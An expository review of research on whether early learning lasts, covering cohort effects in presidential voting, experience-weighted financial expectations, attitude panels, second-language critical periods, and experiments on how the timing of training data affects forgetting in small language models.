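One way around the identification problem is to measure what each cohort lived through. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* recommends measuring such causes directly, because age, survey year and birth year are only proxies for them. Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021) did this for American voters in *The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, using presidents' approval ratings as a record of political events.

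In surveys from the five elections between 2000 and 2016, white voters' support for Republicans peaked and dipped at different ages in each election. Plotted by birth year, the curves lined up, with peaks among people born around 1941 and 1968 and a dip among those born around 1952. This pattern stayed with the same cohorts for 16 years. The identification problem does not affect these bends because it applies only to straight-line trends.

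The researchers then modelled a voter's preference as a running tally:

generational effect = Ω × Σ wᵢ × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the president's approval rating, minus 50, in the year the voter was age i. The sign is reversed for Democratic presidents, so a popular Republican and an unpopular Democrat both count in the Republicans' favor. Eisenhower's 71 percent in 1960 counts as +21, and Kennedy's 88 percent in 1961 counts as −38. The weight wᵢ is how much events at age i matter, and Ω scales the total effect for each group of voters. The model also includes separate age and period effects.

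The model can estimate how much childhood events matter even though everyone interviewed was an adult. For example, a 45-year-old interviewed in 2012 was 14 in 1981, when Reagan's approval averaged 66 percent. Because the 215,693 respondents were born in many different years, the model can estimate the weights on events at age 14 that best explain how people vote as adults.

The estimated weight of events in shaping party preference was almost zero at age 1, highest between 14 and 24, and back to zero at around 60. Events at about 18 mattered nearly three times as much as events later in life. A generation's party preference was nearly fixed by age 40.

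The model explained 81 percent of the variation in voting between groups, but a simpler model with only election years, race and region already explained 74 percent. The full model's advantage was much larger among white voters outside the South, where it explained 59 percent and the simpler model explained 29 percent. The generational effect was less than half as large among minority voters as among white voters, so the age curve mostly describes white Americans. Ghitza and colleagues suggest several reasons for this difference, including that many immigrants spent their teenage years in another country.

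The estimated weight of a year of political events varies with age, which contradicts the simple version of the volume explanation, in which only the amount of experience matters. The low weights in childhood may only reflect a lack of exposure, since very young children hardly follow politics. Lack of exposure does not as easily explain why events count less at 50 than at 18, because middle-aged people usually follow the news more closely than teenagers.

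The decline after 24 fits the timing explanation, but it also fits the depth explanation. Once a woman thinks of herself as a Democrat, has Democratic friends and reads newspapers they recommend, she may explain away a Democratic president's failures. Later events would then change her vote less because of what she has built on her first loyalty, even if age has not made her less able to change. The model cannot distinguish the two explanations because it includes no measure of what depends on a voter's party preference.

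The equation also assumes some of the durability that it seems to reveal. It gives an event at age 18 the same weight whether the voter is 25 or 65 at the time of the survey, so it doesn't let the event's influence fade. The simple comparison by birth year is better evidence that preferences last, since the same cohorts stood out in election after election.

These results count against the idea that the earliest lessons last longest. By this curve, Tom, who learned about honesty at 15, started at a better age than Marta, who was 3. But presidential approval ratings do not measure what parents teach at home, and children may learn honesty from family life long before they understand anything about presidents. The peak also fits the suggestion that adolescence is a sensitive period for social learning, although the brain evidence for that is limited.

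### How to weigh a lifetime of experience

Ghitza and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each age. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used a formula with only one adjustable number. In *Depression Babies* (2011), they asked whether people who have lived through poor stock markets avoid financial risk. They calculated each person's average experience of returns as:

experience = Σ w(k) × return k years ago

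w(k) = (age − k)^λ / Σⱼ (age − j)^λ

Both sums run from one year ago back to the start of the person's life, and dividing by the second sum makes the weights add up to 1. Since age − k is how old the person was at the time, a positive λ gives more weight to recent years and a negative λ gives more weight to early years. If λ is 0, every year counts equally.

| λ | Weight of a year at age 10, relative to one at age 40 | Share of a 50-year-old's total weight from before age 25 |
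|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 times as much | 84% |
| 0 | The same | 49% |
| 1 | A quarter | 24% |
| 1.5 | An eighth | 17% |

In the Survey of Consumer Finances between 1960 and 2007, people who had experienced low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own stocks and more pessimistic about future returns. For the stock-market measures, estimates of the weighting parameter λ were roughly between 1 and 2, which means recent returns counted most and those from decades earlier had much less influence, but still some.

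Early experience had no especially lasting effect on willingness to take risks, which counts against a general rule that whatever people learn first lasts longest. But the formula can only produce weights that rise with age, fall with age or stay level, not a peak at 18, so a positive λ does not refute the impressionable-years hypothesis. Young children also know nothing about stock returns, which would push λ up even if returns at 20 mattered more than returns at 50.

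Their later study explains why the young might change more easily without any special plasticity. Malmendier and Nagel (2016), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, used 57 years of survey data on how much inflation Americans expect. Young people changed their expectations more when inflation surprised them. In a simplified form of the model, a person with n years of experience updates as follows:

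new expectation = old expectation + (θ/n) × surprise

If θ is 1, a person's expectation is a plain average of everything they have experienced. The newest year makes up one-twentieth of that average after 20 years of experience and one-sixtieth after 60. The same surprise therefore changes the younger person's expectation three times as much, although both people weight every year equally. Malmendier and Nagel estimated θ at about 3, which gives recent years more weight. People then adjust their expectations by 15 percent of a surprise after 20 years of experience and by 5 percent after 60.

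In one version of the volume explanation, people become harder to change because they have already experienced so much. This can explain why surveys find young adults more open to change. It may also explain part of the fall in weights in the voting model, which adds up experiences without diluting older ones. But it predicts that openness declines gradually throughout life. Krosnick and Alwin found a quick drop after early adulthood and little change afterwards, which fits a sensitive period better.

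The same equation shows that early learning does not last just because young people change easily. When θ is 1, a year lived at age 20 starts with a large weight, but later years dilute it, and by 60 it counts exactly as much as the latest year. When θ is 3, the weight of that year falls from 15 percent at 20 to about 0.5 percent at 60, a tenth of the latest year's weight. To find out whether people keep what they learned when young, researchers have to interview the same people again.

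### Settled or still updating?

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested whether adults' changes of mind last. They analysed 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of Americans three times over four years between 2006 and 2014.

They compared two models. In the active-updating model, people revise their views and keep the revised version until something changes it again. In the settled-dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency, and any departure from it is temporary. A woman who answers 2 on a five-point scale and then 4 should answer about 4 the next time if she has updated. If her disposition is settled, the best guess is 3, the average of her two answers. Kiley and Vaisey combined the models in one equation:

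third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

If φ is 0.5, the two earlier answers predict the third equally well, as we would expect if people's dispositions were settled. If φ is 1, only the more recent of the two helps predict the third. The other parameter, β, measures how consistent people's answers are overall.

Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 measures showed no evidence of updating. For example, φ was 0.62 for the question of whether abortion should be legal after rape, higher than for three-quarters of the measures. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If these changes had all been temporary or mistaken, about 129 people would have repeated the new answer in the third interview by chance, but 147 did. Only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the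 sample, therefore seem to have changed their minds for good.

Age made a consistent difference on only 22 of the 183 measures. Younger people updated more on 14 of these, and older people updated more on the other eight. For political ideology and whether most people can be trusted, all signs of updating disappeared after age 30. Most of the measures did not show the pattern the impressionable-years hypothesis predicts, but the youngest respondents were already 18. Henry and Sears (2009) found that symbolic racism, a form of prejudice that people express through moral and political complaints about Black Americans, was already largely formed by voting age and became firmer during adulthood.

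These results make it unlikely that most adults keep forming new values in response to their surroundings. They provide much less evidence about why adults are stable, because all three explanations predict settled dispositions. This method also counts random errors as temporary changes, which makes people seem more settled than they are. If an event shifted everyone by the same amount, the constant in the equation would absorb the shift.

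Over four ordinary years, people may also have had little reason to change. Attitudes to gay rights come closer to testing durability, because leading politicians changed their positions during the study and the subject was constantly in the news. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, so adults with settled views can change them under enough pressure. Support for legal marijuana also rose in those years, but individuals showed little lasting change, so most of the shift apparently came from younger generations replacing older ones.

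Small changes can also add up. If each person has a 1 percent chance of permanently changing a view in any two-year period, independent of earlier periods, about 18 percent will have changed it at least once after 40 years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that short panels tend to show stability, while longer ones show changes after major events in people's lives. It analyses six long-running panels with a model that allows for both early imprinting and later change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers have disagreed because they asked whether people change instead of how much. It proposes measuring what share of the lasting differences in a panel comes from change within individuals. A large share would limit how much early learning can explain, but a small share could also result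 from adults living in unchanging surroundings.

In the American panels, Kiley and Vaisey found that people updated their party loyalty more than their other political attitudes, and also reported it more consistently. If central attitudes resist change, as the depth explanation holds, party loyalty should have been among the most settled, since attachments to political groups were more central than positions on issues in the New Zealand survey.

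This is consistent with the depth explanation, because φ measures whether changes last, not how many people change. Party loyalty may rarely change, but when it does, the new loyalty may last because friends and other opinions come to support it. Kiley and Vaisey give a similar explanation for lasting public changes, such as registering with a new party or joining a church. To test whether such support also prevents change, researchers would have to measure it before an event like Watergate, then compare people of the same age who held the same view equally firmly but had different amounts of support for it.

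## Separating age of onset from exposure in second-language learning

Surveys of values record when people were born, but rarely how much they were taught a particular value. Researchers who study second languages, by contrast, can ask when a learner started, estimate how much of the language she has heard since, and compare her grammar with that of native speakers.

An immigrant's age at testing is always her age on arrival plus her years in the country, so second-language researchers still face the same obstacle as survey researchers. The sociologist Gillian Stevens (2006) called it the age-length-onset problem.

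Researchers can partly separate age of onset from exposure in second-language learning because years of residence are only a rough measure of exposure. Two people can both arrive at 20 and stay for ten years, yet one may speak English all day while the other rarely speaks it. By measuring how much each person uses English, researchers can compare people who differ in exposure but have the same age at arrival, length of stay and current age.

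Researchers in this field often use "critical period" whenever people who start later do less well, whatever the cause. Adults do learn languages, so in Knudsen's terms the question is whether there is a sensitive period.

### Early and late arrivals

In a classic 1989 study, Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport asked 46 native speakers of Chinese or Korean, who had moved to the United States between the ages of 3 and 39, to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. Among those who had arrived by 15, earlier arrivals did much better, with a correlation of −0.87 between age on arrival and test score. The correlation was only −0.16 among those who had arrived at 17 or later. Johnson and Newport concluded that the ability to learn a language declines through childhood and levels off after puberty.

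Vanhove (2013), in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, objects that this argument confuses correlations with slopes. The slope is the number of points a learner loses for each year of delay. The correlation also depends on how widely scores vary:

correlation = slope × (spread of arrival ages / spread of scores)

Suppose scores fall by 1.2 points for each year that arrival is delayed, among both early and late arrivals, and arrival ages have a standard deviation of 5 years in both groups. If scores have a standard deviation of 8 points among early arrivals and 20 among late ones, the correlation between arrival age and score is −0.75 in the early group and −0.30 in the late group, although a year's delay lowers scores equally in both. Late arrivals' scores often vary more, perhaps because adults differ more in education and in how much they use the new language.

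Johnson and Newport were right that scores in their own sample hardly changed with arrival age after puberty. But when David Birdsong and Michelle Molis repeated the study with Spanish speakers, scores fell more steeply with arrival age among people who had arrived after about 27 than among earlier arrivals.

Vanhove then fitted slopes to data from a 2010 study by Robert DeKeyser and colleagues. They had tested Russian speakers in North America and Israel and reported evidence for a critical period in both places.

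| | North America (76 people) | Israel (62 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost per year of delay, on a test of 204 sentences | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Variation explained by one straight line | 65% | 63% |
| Variation explained by a line with a bend at 18 | 66% | 63% |
| Arrival age at which a bend fits best | 16 | 6 |

The bend at age 16 in the North American data was borderline significant, and the bend at age 6 in the Israeli data did not improve the fit. Vanhove concludes that a straight line describes both groups well enough, and that explaining them does not require a critical period.

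Even the straight line may exaggerate the harm done by a late start. In the North American sample, the correlation between arrival age and score was −0.80, but holding age at testing constant reduced it to −0.29. People who arrived late were also older when they took the test, and a 65-year-old may struggle to concentrate on 204 recorded sentences however well she knows the language. The smaller figure is not reliable either, because arrival age and age at testing were so closely linked that holding one constant leaves little variation in the other.

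### From final grammar to learning rate

Learners' final grammar scores can decline steadily with starting age even if their ability to learn drops suddenly. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker, in *A critical period for second language acquisition* (2018), give an example in which the ability to learn grammar collapses at 15 and complete mastery takes ten years. A child who starts at 5 has just enough time. One who starts at 6 has only nine years before the collapse, and one who starts at 7 has eight. Final scores therefore decline with starting ages after 5, although the ability to learn doesn't change until 15.

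Short experiments can't directly measure the ability to learn a language, because adults learn faster than children in the first few months, perhaps by using conscious strategies. The advantage of an early start appears only after years.

Hartshorne and colleagues therefore tried to work out the learning rate from the scores of people who had started at many different ages and had been learning for different lengths of time. This required a huge sample. They wrote an online grammar quiz that guessed each person's native language and dialect of English, and people shared it more than 300,000 times on Facebook. The researchers ended up with usable answers from 669,498 people, including native speakers. They modelled the share of English grammar that a person knows as:

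knowledge = 1 − e^(−E × R)

Here R is the yearly learning rate, r, added up over all the years since the person started. E is a reduction for learners who hear less English than monolinguals do. The rate r is constant up to a certain age and then falls along an S-shaped curve. The researchers estimated that age and the steepness of the fall from the data.

As a simplified example, suppose r is 0.2 until age 17.4 and 0.1 afterwards, E is 1, and three people each learn English for 20 years.

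| Starting age | R after 20 years | Share of the grammar still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.24 | 4% |
| 15 | 2.24 | 11% |
| 25 | 2.00 | 14% |

In this model, the person who starts at 25 can catch up with the first through extra exposure, but it takes her 32 years instead of 20.

The model that best fit the real data had a learning rate that stayed level until age 17.4 and then declined. It explained 89 percent of the variation in average scores. A model in which the rate never changed, which is a simple version of the volume explanation, explained 66 percent. The decline also began at about the same age for grammar that native speakers master by 7 or 8 as for grammar they master later.

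Learners still had to start well before 17 to do as well as possible, because grammar takes so long to perfect. Even native speakers kept improving until about 30. Among people with at least 30 years of experience who had learned English mainly in English-speaking countries, starting age made little difference to final scores up to age 12. After that, scores fell by about 0.07 standard deviations for each year of delay.

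Hartshorne and colleagues also explain why earlier studies disagreed. They repeatedly drew samples of 69 people from their own data, matching the size of Johnson and Newport's study with its native speakers included. Results varied so much between samples that Johnson and Newport's findings and the conflicting replications could all have come from the same population by chance. By this standard, the two samples in Vanhove's reanalysis, of 76 and 62 people, are also too small to rule out a bend.

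None of this measures durability. Knowledge in the equation can only grow, so the model can't represent a language that someone learned and then lost. A learning rate that falls at age 17.4 is evidence that plasticity falls, which the timing explanation requires, but it doesn't show that what people learned before then is any harder to remove.

### One cutoff or several?

van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, reanalysed the same data and dispute the single cutoff. They fitted the model separately to different kinds of learner. For monolinguals, people bilingual from infancy and those who moved to an English-speaking country early, a smooth decline in learning rate fitted better than a sudden one. Only two groups showed a break. It came at 18.6 for people who learned English outside English-speaking countries, and at 19.0 for those who moved to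 one later.

Both sides agree that the learning rate falls. Both versions of the model assume a decline that is steeper at some ages than at others, as the reading-group notes *Some thoughts on van der Slik et al. 2021* (2022) point out. The two sides disagree about whether the rate stays level before falling and what causes it to fall.

Van der Slik and colleagues suggest that schooling causes the cutoff. This is hard to rule out because exposure (E) and learning rate (r) appear in the equation only as a product, and the model gives each type of learner one value of E for life. If people hear and study less English after they leave school at 18, that loss of exposure appears in the model as a fall in the learning rate. The apparent effect of timing would then be due to the amount of exposure.

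The separate fits also have a weakness. Monolinguals all start at birth, so their age equals their years of exposure. If their improvement slows at 15, they may have become worse at learning or may have less left to learn, and telling these apart requires an assumption about the normal shape of the learning curve. A separate fit for monolinguals lacks the comparison between people who started at different ages, which is what makes the original model informative. Hartshorne (2024) lists a rebuttal, submitted to a journal, whose title denies that there is evidence of different age effects in different groups of bilinguals.

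In *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, Chen and Hartshorne (2021) added new participants and used a more flexible curve that could represent a gradual decline as easily as a sudden one. They defined the cutoff as the age at which the learning rate had dropped to 95 percent of its original level. In four versions of the analysis, the cutoff fell between 17.9 and 18.3 years, with confidence intervals that together ran from 17.0 to 19.4.

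A larger sample makes the estimated cutoff more precise but does not separate E from r, and Chen and Hartshorne acknowledge that they did not address changes in how much English the learners hear. They do offer one piece of evidence that exposure does not explain everything. The chance that people call English one of their main languages falls steadily with starting age, up to at least 30, with no sudden change around 18. But two people who both call English a main language can hear very different amounts of it. The finding also concerns starting age, whereas leaving school would change the exposure of everyone who reached 18, whenever they started.

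The same doubt applies to presidential politics, where Ghitza and colleagues found that events influence people most between the ages of 14 and 24. Both curves turn at about the age when people leave school and often home. Either a change in the brain or a change in how people live could explain both results.

### Counting exposure instead of years

To find out how much exposure matters, researchers have to measure it in more detail. In *Aptitude and experience as predictors of grammatical proficiency in adult Greek-English bilinguals*, Prela, Llompart and Dąbrowska (2022) tested 75 Greek speakers who had moved to Britain at age 17 or later (27 on average). Participants estimated how much Greek and English they had used in each of five periods of their lives. For example, someone who used both equally during six years of secondary school was credited with three years of each. The researchers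 then added up the years for each language and calculated Greek's share of the total.

That share predicted English grammar better than length of residence did. Its correlation with the English score was −0.45 (negative because more Greek means less English), compared with 0.26 for length of residence. When both were in the same statistical model, only the share had a significant effect. In the final model for English, it accounted for 20 percent of the variation in scores, with a coefficient of −0.454. For Greek, it accounted for 4 percent, with a coefficient of −0.093, presumably because everyone had already had plenty of Greek.

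However, the share of someone's life spent speaking a language depends partly on when they started. Suppose two women spoke only Greek until they moved to Britain, and each has spoken only English in the ten years since. If one arrived at 20 and the other at 40, English makes up a third of the first woman's life and a fifth of the second's. Their scores differ because they started at different ages, even though they have had the same amount of English.

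The published correlations imply that the Greek share has a correlation of about 0.45 with age on arrival, and that age on arrival has a correlation of about −0.34 with English grammar. If we hold arrival age constant, the correlation between the Greek share and English grammar only shrinks from −0.45 to about −0.35. If we hold the Greek share constant, the correlation between arrival age and English grammar shrinks from −0.34 to about −0.17, which could be chance in a sample of 75. So among people who arrived as adults, exposure seems to matter more than timing. But nobody in the study arrived as a child, so it provides little evidence about the advantages of learning a language in childhood.

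In *A Data‐Driven Approach to the Issue of 'Catching Up With Monolinguals'*, De Cat, Gusnanto and colleagues (2026) studied 218 children aged 5 to 9 in Britain, France and the Netherlands, 123 of whom were growing up with more than one language. They measured exposure in month-equivalents, which are months multiplied by the share of the time that a child hears the language. A seven-year-old who has heard English 40 percent of the time since birth has had 84 × 0.4, or about 34 month-equivalents.

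On average, these multilingual children performed within the monolingual range in grammar once they had had at least 59 month-equivalents of exposure to the language used at school, about as much as a monolingual child has had by her fifth birthday. Further exposure made less difference after about 57 month-equivalents. The researchers found no clear threshold for vocabulary, and children's cognitive abilities and the richness of their experience with the language predicted vocabulary scores better than total exposure did.

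De Cat and colleagues set the grammar threshold at the point where exposure stopped making a statistically significant difference, but exposure may still matter beyond it. Vanhove's warning about small samples applies here too, because a real difference can fail to reach significance. Still, the result fits Ebbinghaus's diminishing returns, and suggests that the first few years' worth of exposure to a language matters far more than later exposure, whatever the child's age when she hears it.

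Another way to look for an effect of exposure is to compare people who started learning at the same age. *It's input that matters most, not age*, a commentary that argues for the volume explanation, describes Italians who all arrived in an English-speaking country at about age 6. They still had foreign accents as adults, and those who spoke Italian more often had stronger accents. Timing can't explain this difference, since their starting age was the same. But people who speak more Italian also practise a competing set of sounds, so less exposure to English may not be the only reason for their accents.

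Heritage speakers, who grow up with one language at home and another in the society around them, provide a harder test for the timing explanation. In *Beyond age*, Prela, Dąbrowska and Llompart (2024) compared 31 heritage speakers of Greek in English-speaking countries with 35 people from Greece who had moved to Britain as adults. Each group judged sentences in its weaker language, on tests where guessing would give 50 percent.

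| | First exposure | Average score | Monolinguals' average | Share within or above the monolingual range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage speakers, tested in Greek | Around birth | 68% | 92% | 19% |
| Late learners, tested in English | Lessons from about 8, life in Britain from about 28 | 69% | 83% | 34% |

The heritage speakers had heard Greek almost from birth, yet they fell further short of monolinguals than the late learners did. Prela and colleagues put the gap at about five standard deviations for the heritage speakers and two for the late learners. Measuring in standard deviations somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because Greek monolinguals' scores vary so little. In percentage points, the gaps are 24 and 14.

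An early start was not enough. The heritage speakers' scores also ranged from 49 to 98 percent, which suggests that much of the difference between them came from what happened after the early start. The study can't show whether the low scorers once knew Greek grammar and lost it or never finished learning it, and only a loss would be evidence about durability.

### When the first language stops

International adoption is close to the case of the girl who spends two years with an honest grandmother and then never hears honesty mentioned again. A child adopted into another country usually stops hearing her first language within days, and her new family seldom speaks it.

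Christophe Pallier and colleagues (2003) tested eight adults born in Korea and adopted by French families between the ages of 3 and 8. They had presumably spoken Korean well before they were adopted. As adults, they were no better than native French speakers at telling Korean sentences from sentences in other unfamiliar languages, and brain scans found no special response to Korean. Several years of exposure at an age when children learn languages easily left no trace that these tests could detect.

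Later studies used more sensitive methods. Lara Pierce and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of girls aged 9 to 17 who had been adopted from China into French-speaking families at about one year old and no longer understood any Chinese. When the girls heard the tones that distinguish Chinese words, their brains responded mainly on the left side, much like those of girls who still spoke Chinese. Girls who had only ever spoken French showed a different pattern.

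Jiyoun Choi and colleagues (2017) looked for savings in relearning, as Ebbinghaus had. They trained Korean-born adults who had been adopted and raised in the Netherlands to tell apart three kinds of Korean consonant that Dutch speakers find hard to distinguish. The adoptees did no better than Dutch speakers at first, but improved more with training. People adopted before six months of age had as large an advantage as people adopted after 17 months.

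These findings fit together if early exposure leaves a trace that people cannot use until they start relearning. Pallier's participants might have relearned Korean quickly too, but his team did not train them. Plantinga and colleagues' speech-recognition models showed the same pattern.

The last of Choi's results counts against the volume explanation, which predicts a bigger advantage for people who heard Korean three times as long. But the study had only 29 adoptees, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The timing explanation is also hard to assess, because all the adoptees heard their first language early and the studies have no late-learned language to compare it with. A fair comparison would need adults who spent a few years immersed in a foreign language, then heard none of it for decades.

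The closest available comparison is with Bahrick's former students of Spanish, who still knew a good deal of it after decades of hardly using it. The adopted Korean children had started younger and heard far more of their language, yet they seemed to lose it completely. The two groups took very different tests, and most of the children had been too young to read much Korean. But if the contrast is roughly right, neither an early start nor a large amount of exposure is enough to make a language last.

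The depth explanation might account for it. A student who learns that "perro" means "dog" attaches the Spanish word to an English word she keeps using every day. A child adopted from Korea loses nearly everything her Korean was attached to, including the people she spoke it with. Nobody has tested this explanation on the two groups, and the students may also have kept their Spanish because they were older and had studied it deliberately.

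### When the first language starts late

Most people who learn a second language late already have a first. To find out how much the first language matters, researchers need to study people who had little or no language in early childhood. Some deaf children are in this position because they can't hear the speech around them and their families don't sign.

In 2002, Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi compared two groups of deaf adults who had started learning American Sign Language at similar ages, well after early childhood. One group was born hearing and learned to speak before going deaf. The other was born deaf and had little language of any kind before learning to sign. The group that had learned to speak understood complex signed sentences much better, although speech and sign use entirely different words and grammar.

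In a second comparison, the researchers tested English in three groups who had all started learning it at school age. Deaf people who had signed since infancy did about as well as hearing people who had grown up with another spoken language. Both groups did much better than deaf people with little early language. An early language therefore helps people learn a later one, even when one is signed and the other is spoken.

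This is some of the best human evidence that later learning depends on earlier learning. The two groups of signers started learning sign language at similar ages, so that age can't explain the difference between them. But timing may still matter, because there may be a sensitive period for learning a first language. People who had no early language missed whatever effect language has on a young brain, and that effect might be impossible to produce later.

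In *Rethinking the critical period for language*, Mayberry and Kluender (2017) use research on American Sign Language to question whether second-language learning is the right evidence for a critical period. The commentary *Is there a critical period for L1 but not L2* replies that the difference between late first and late second languages shows only that an early first language helps, and that starting a second language late could still do harm, though less than starting a first language late. It also mentions experiments in which young children and adults received exactly the same input from miniature invented languages but learned the patterns quite differently. Exposure to the invented languages can't explain that difference, but adults bring a lifetime of other language to the task as well as an older brain.

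Mayberry and her co-authors measured how much a later language depends on an earlier one, not how hard the earlier one is to lose. Pallier's adoptees learned Korean at the normal age and then learned French like natives. If Mayberry is right, their Korean helped them learn French, yet they still lost it. Learning French may have required a general ability they gained by learning Korean, such as knowing how to build sentences, but no particular Korean word or rule.

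Values might divide in the same way. A child whose parents teach her never to lie also learns to notice what other people expect of her and to act against her own wishes. Much of her later moral learning could depend on those abilities. If she later joined a community with different rules, she might keep the abilities and lose the rule against lying.

### What carries over to values

Researchers can score language learners against native speakers and treat differences as shortfalls. Hartshorne and colleagues scored only the quiz questions that at least 70 percent of native-speaking adults answered the same way in each of 13 dialects of English. Honesty has no comparable standard, and someone who comes to value it at 30 may become stricter about it than people who grew up with it. Results about who reaches a native standard are therefore weak evidence of who will hold a value most firmly.

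A second language also need not contradict the first, whereas Marta's firm directly opposes her honesty. The adoptees lost their first language without anyone arguing against it, so a value that a group attacks every day might disappear faster. On the other hand, a child adopted into a French family has no occasion to speak Korean, but she can practise honesty anywhere.

Zhao and Shirai (2026), in *Ultimate attainment in L2 semantics*, studied what happens where two languages conflict. Chinese uses the same verb for turning on an air conditioner and opening a door, but Japanese requires different verbs. The researchers asked 66 Chinese learners of Japanese and 32 native speakers to rate phrases of this kind. Learners who had lived in Japan for more than ten years accepted the correct Japanese phrases as readily as native speakers did, but they also still accepted phrases that are correct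 only in Chinese.

Zhao and Shirai suggest that learners constantly hear the right phrase but seldom hear anyone correct the wrong one. Moral habits could survive in the same way. A man who grew up among casual liars and joins an honest firm will see colleagues admit their mistakes, and may learn to do so himself. If nobody objects to the small lies he tells customers on the phone, he may keep telling them for decades, but that wouldn't show that the habit was hard to change.

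## Moving the same training data earlier: effects on retained skills

Second-language researchers have to estimate how much of a language each learner has heard. With a language model, researchers can fix the training data in advance and change only when the model trains on it. The experiments below mostly test skills such as predicting music notation, which are much simpler than values, but they do measure how well those skills last.

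### Music, then chemistry

Feng and colleagues train each model in three stages. The model first learns from general web text, then learns a target skill, usually from tunes in text notation and writing about music. Finally it trains on something else, usually chemistry, and the researchers measure how well it still predicts music text that was not in its training data. Feng first described these experiments in his undergraduate thesis, *Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026).

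Most of the models have 135 million weights and train on about 10 billion tokens of web text. The researchers repeat part of the work with models that have 1 billion weights and train on 20 billion tokens. The music sets contain 30, 150 or 300 million tokens, so even the largest equals about 3 percent of the smaller models' pretraining data. The researchers compare prediction errors because models this small do little better than chance on many tests.

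### When early exposure adds data

In the first experiment, the researchers mixed 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the music set into pretraining. They then post-trained each model on the whole set, repeating it until the model stopped improving on unseen music.

After post-training, the models were almost equally good at music, regardless of what they had seen in pretraining. After the chemistry stage, the models with more early exposure were better at music, for all three sizes of music set. Early exposure therefore made the skill more durable without making it noticeably stronger at first. A developer who tested these models before release would find them about equally good, even though a customer's fine-tuning would damage some of them much more than others.

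Greater exposure can explain this result, because the early music was added to the usual amount. If post-training took five passes through the music set, a model also trained on the whole set once in pretraining would have had six passes, or 20 percent more exposure. The true difference is uncertain, because a model with early exposure may have needed fewer post-training passes before it stopped improving.

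### When the total stays fixed

In the second experiment, each model sees every music token exactly once, and only the split between pretraining and post-training changes. With the 300-million-token set, one model gets all the music in post-training, another gets 75 million tokens in pretraining and 225 million in post-training, and so on up to a model that gets all of it in pretraining and has no post-training.

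Models that saw a larger share of the music data early were worse at music before the chemistry stage and better at it afterwards. This reversal avoids two problems that complicate studies of human forgetting. The models that kept the skill best had started out weaker, so a stronger start can't explain why it lasted. The choice of scale can't explain the reversal either, because rescaling the scores doesn't change which models score higher.

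Total exposure alone can't explain this result, because every model had the same amount. The pooled average used to explain elasticity can't explain it either, because it doesn't depend on the order of training.

The paper is inconsistent about which split is best. According to both its account of the results and the caption of the figure that plots them, retention improves as the early share rises, at all three dataset sizes. Neither mentions a reversal near 100 percent. Yet the summary puts the best split between the two extremes. If retention keeps improving, the best split for retention is 100 percent early. Both descriptions support the conclusion that putting some of the music into pretraining preserves the skill better than putting none there.

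Splitting the data between pretraining and post-training makes more sense for a developer who wants good performance both before and after fine-tuning. Feng's *Resistance to Forgetting* reports earlier runs whose final stage used web text instead of chemistry. In those runs, models with all their music in pretraining resisted forgetting strongly but never became very good at music. An even split usually gave the best performance right after post-training, whereas in the later experiment, putting all the music in post-training did. The different final stage can't explain this disagreement, because performance was measured before that stage began. The best split apparently depends on other details of training.

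### Other skills and other protections

Feng and colleagues also used instruction-following examples as the target, which is closer to what developers teach in post-training. They varied the learning rates in the last two stages and looked for the best trade-offs between keeping the old skill and learning the new one. With the smaller models, early exposure improved the trade-off in all four combinations of target skill and later training.

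Results with the larger models were less uniform. Early exposure helped them retain their music skills, and it also helped with a modern mixture of instruction data. With FLAN, an older instruction dataset, it made no noticeable difference to the trade-off between retaining the skill and learning chemistry. Feng's thesis had counted the FLAN result as an improvement, but the later paper does not.

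Changes to post-training can also make a skill more durable. The researchers tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and replay, which here meant mixing 1 percent general web text into the post-training data. Both helped the smaller models, and combining either with early exposure worked better than early exposure alone. In the larger models, dropout still helped but replay alone did little.

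A change late in base-model training can also protect older abilities, so learning something early is only one of several ways to make it last. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* describes a short midtraining phase designed to make a model less sensitive to changes in its weights. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, this phase reduced forgetting after later mathematics training by 31 percent.

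### Why a separate feature might survive

To explain their results, Feng and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest features of its data first. Following Springer and colleagues, they assume that all three stages involve the same set of possible features and differ in how strong each feature should be. In simplified form, each training step changes a feature's strength, s, by an amount proportional to:

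v × s × (target − s)

Here v is how much the current data use the feature, and the target is the strength that suits those data. The feature doesn't change if any of the three factors is zero, which happens when the current data don't use the feature, when it is already at the target strength, or when it is completely absent. In the last case, training can't create the feature, because it can only change one that is already present to some degree.

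Suppose there are only three features, with made-up strengths:

| Feature | Target in web text | Target in music | Target in chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shared feature that music uses differently | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Feature that only music uses | Not used | 1.1 | Not used |

If pretraining contains no music, the network learns grammar and the weak version of the shared feature, but not the music-only feature. Post-training can't create the music-only feature, so it improves the network's music by raising the shared feature to 1. Training on chemistry then lowers the shared feature back to 0.001, and the improvement is lost.

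Now suppose music makes up 3 percent of pretraining. The pull towards learning the music-only feature is 0.03 × 1.1, or 0.033. The pull towards learning the shared feature is 0.97 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 1, or about 0.031. The network therefore learns the music-only feature first, and in the proof, pretraining stops before the network learns the shared one. Post-training brings the music-only feature to its full strength of 1.1. Chemistry doesn't use that feature, so its strength stays at 1.1.

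The error on music is the sum of the squared distances from the strengths that music needs:

| Pretraining | Error on music after post-training | Error on music after chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| No music | 1.21 | 2.21 |
| 3% music | 1.00 | 1.00 |

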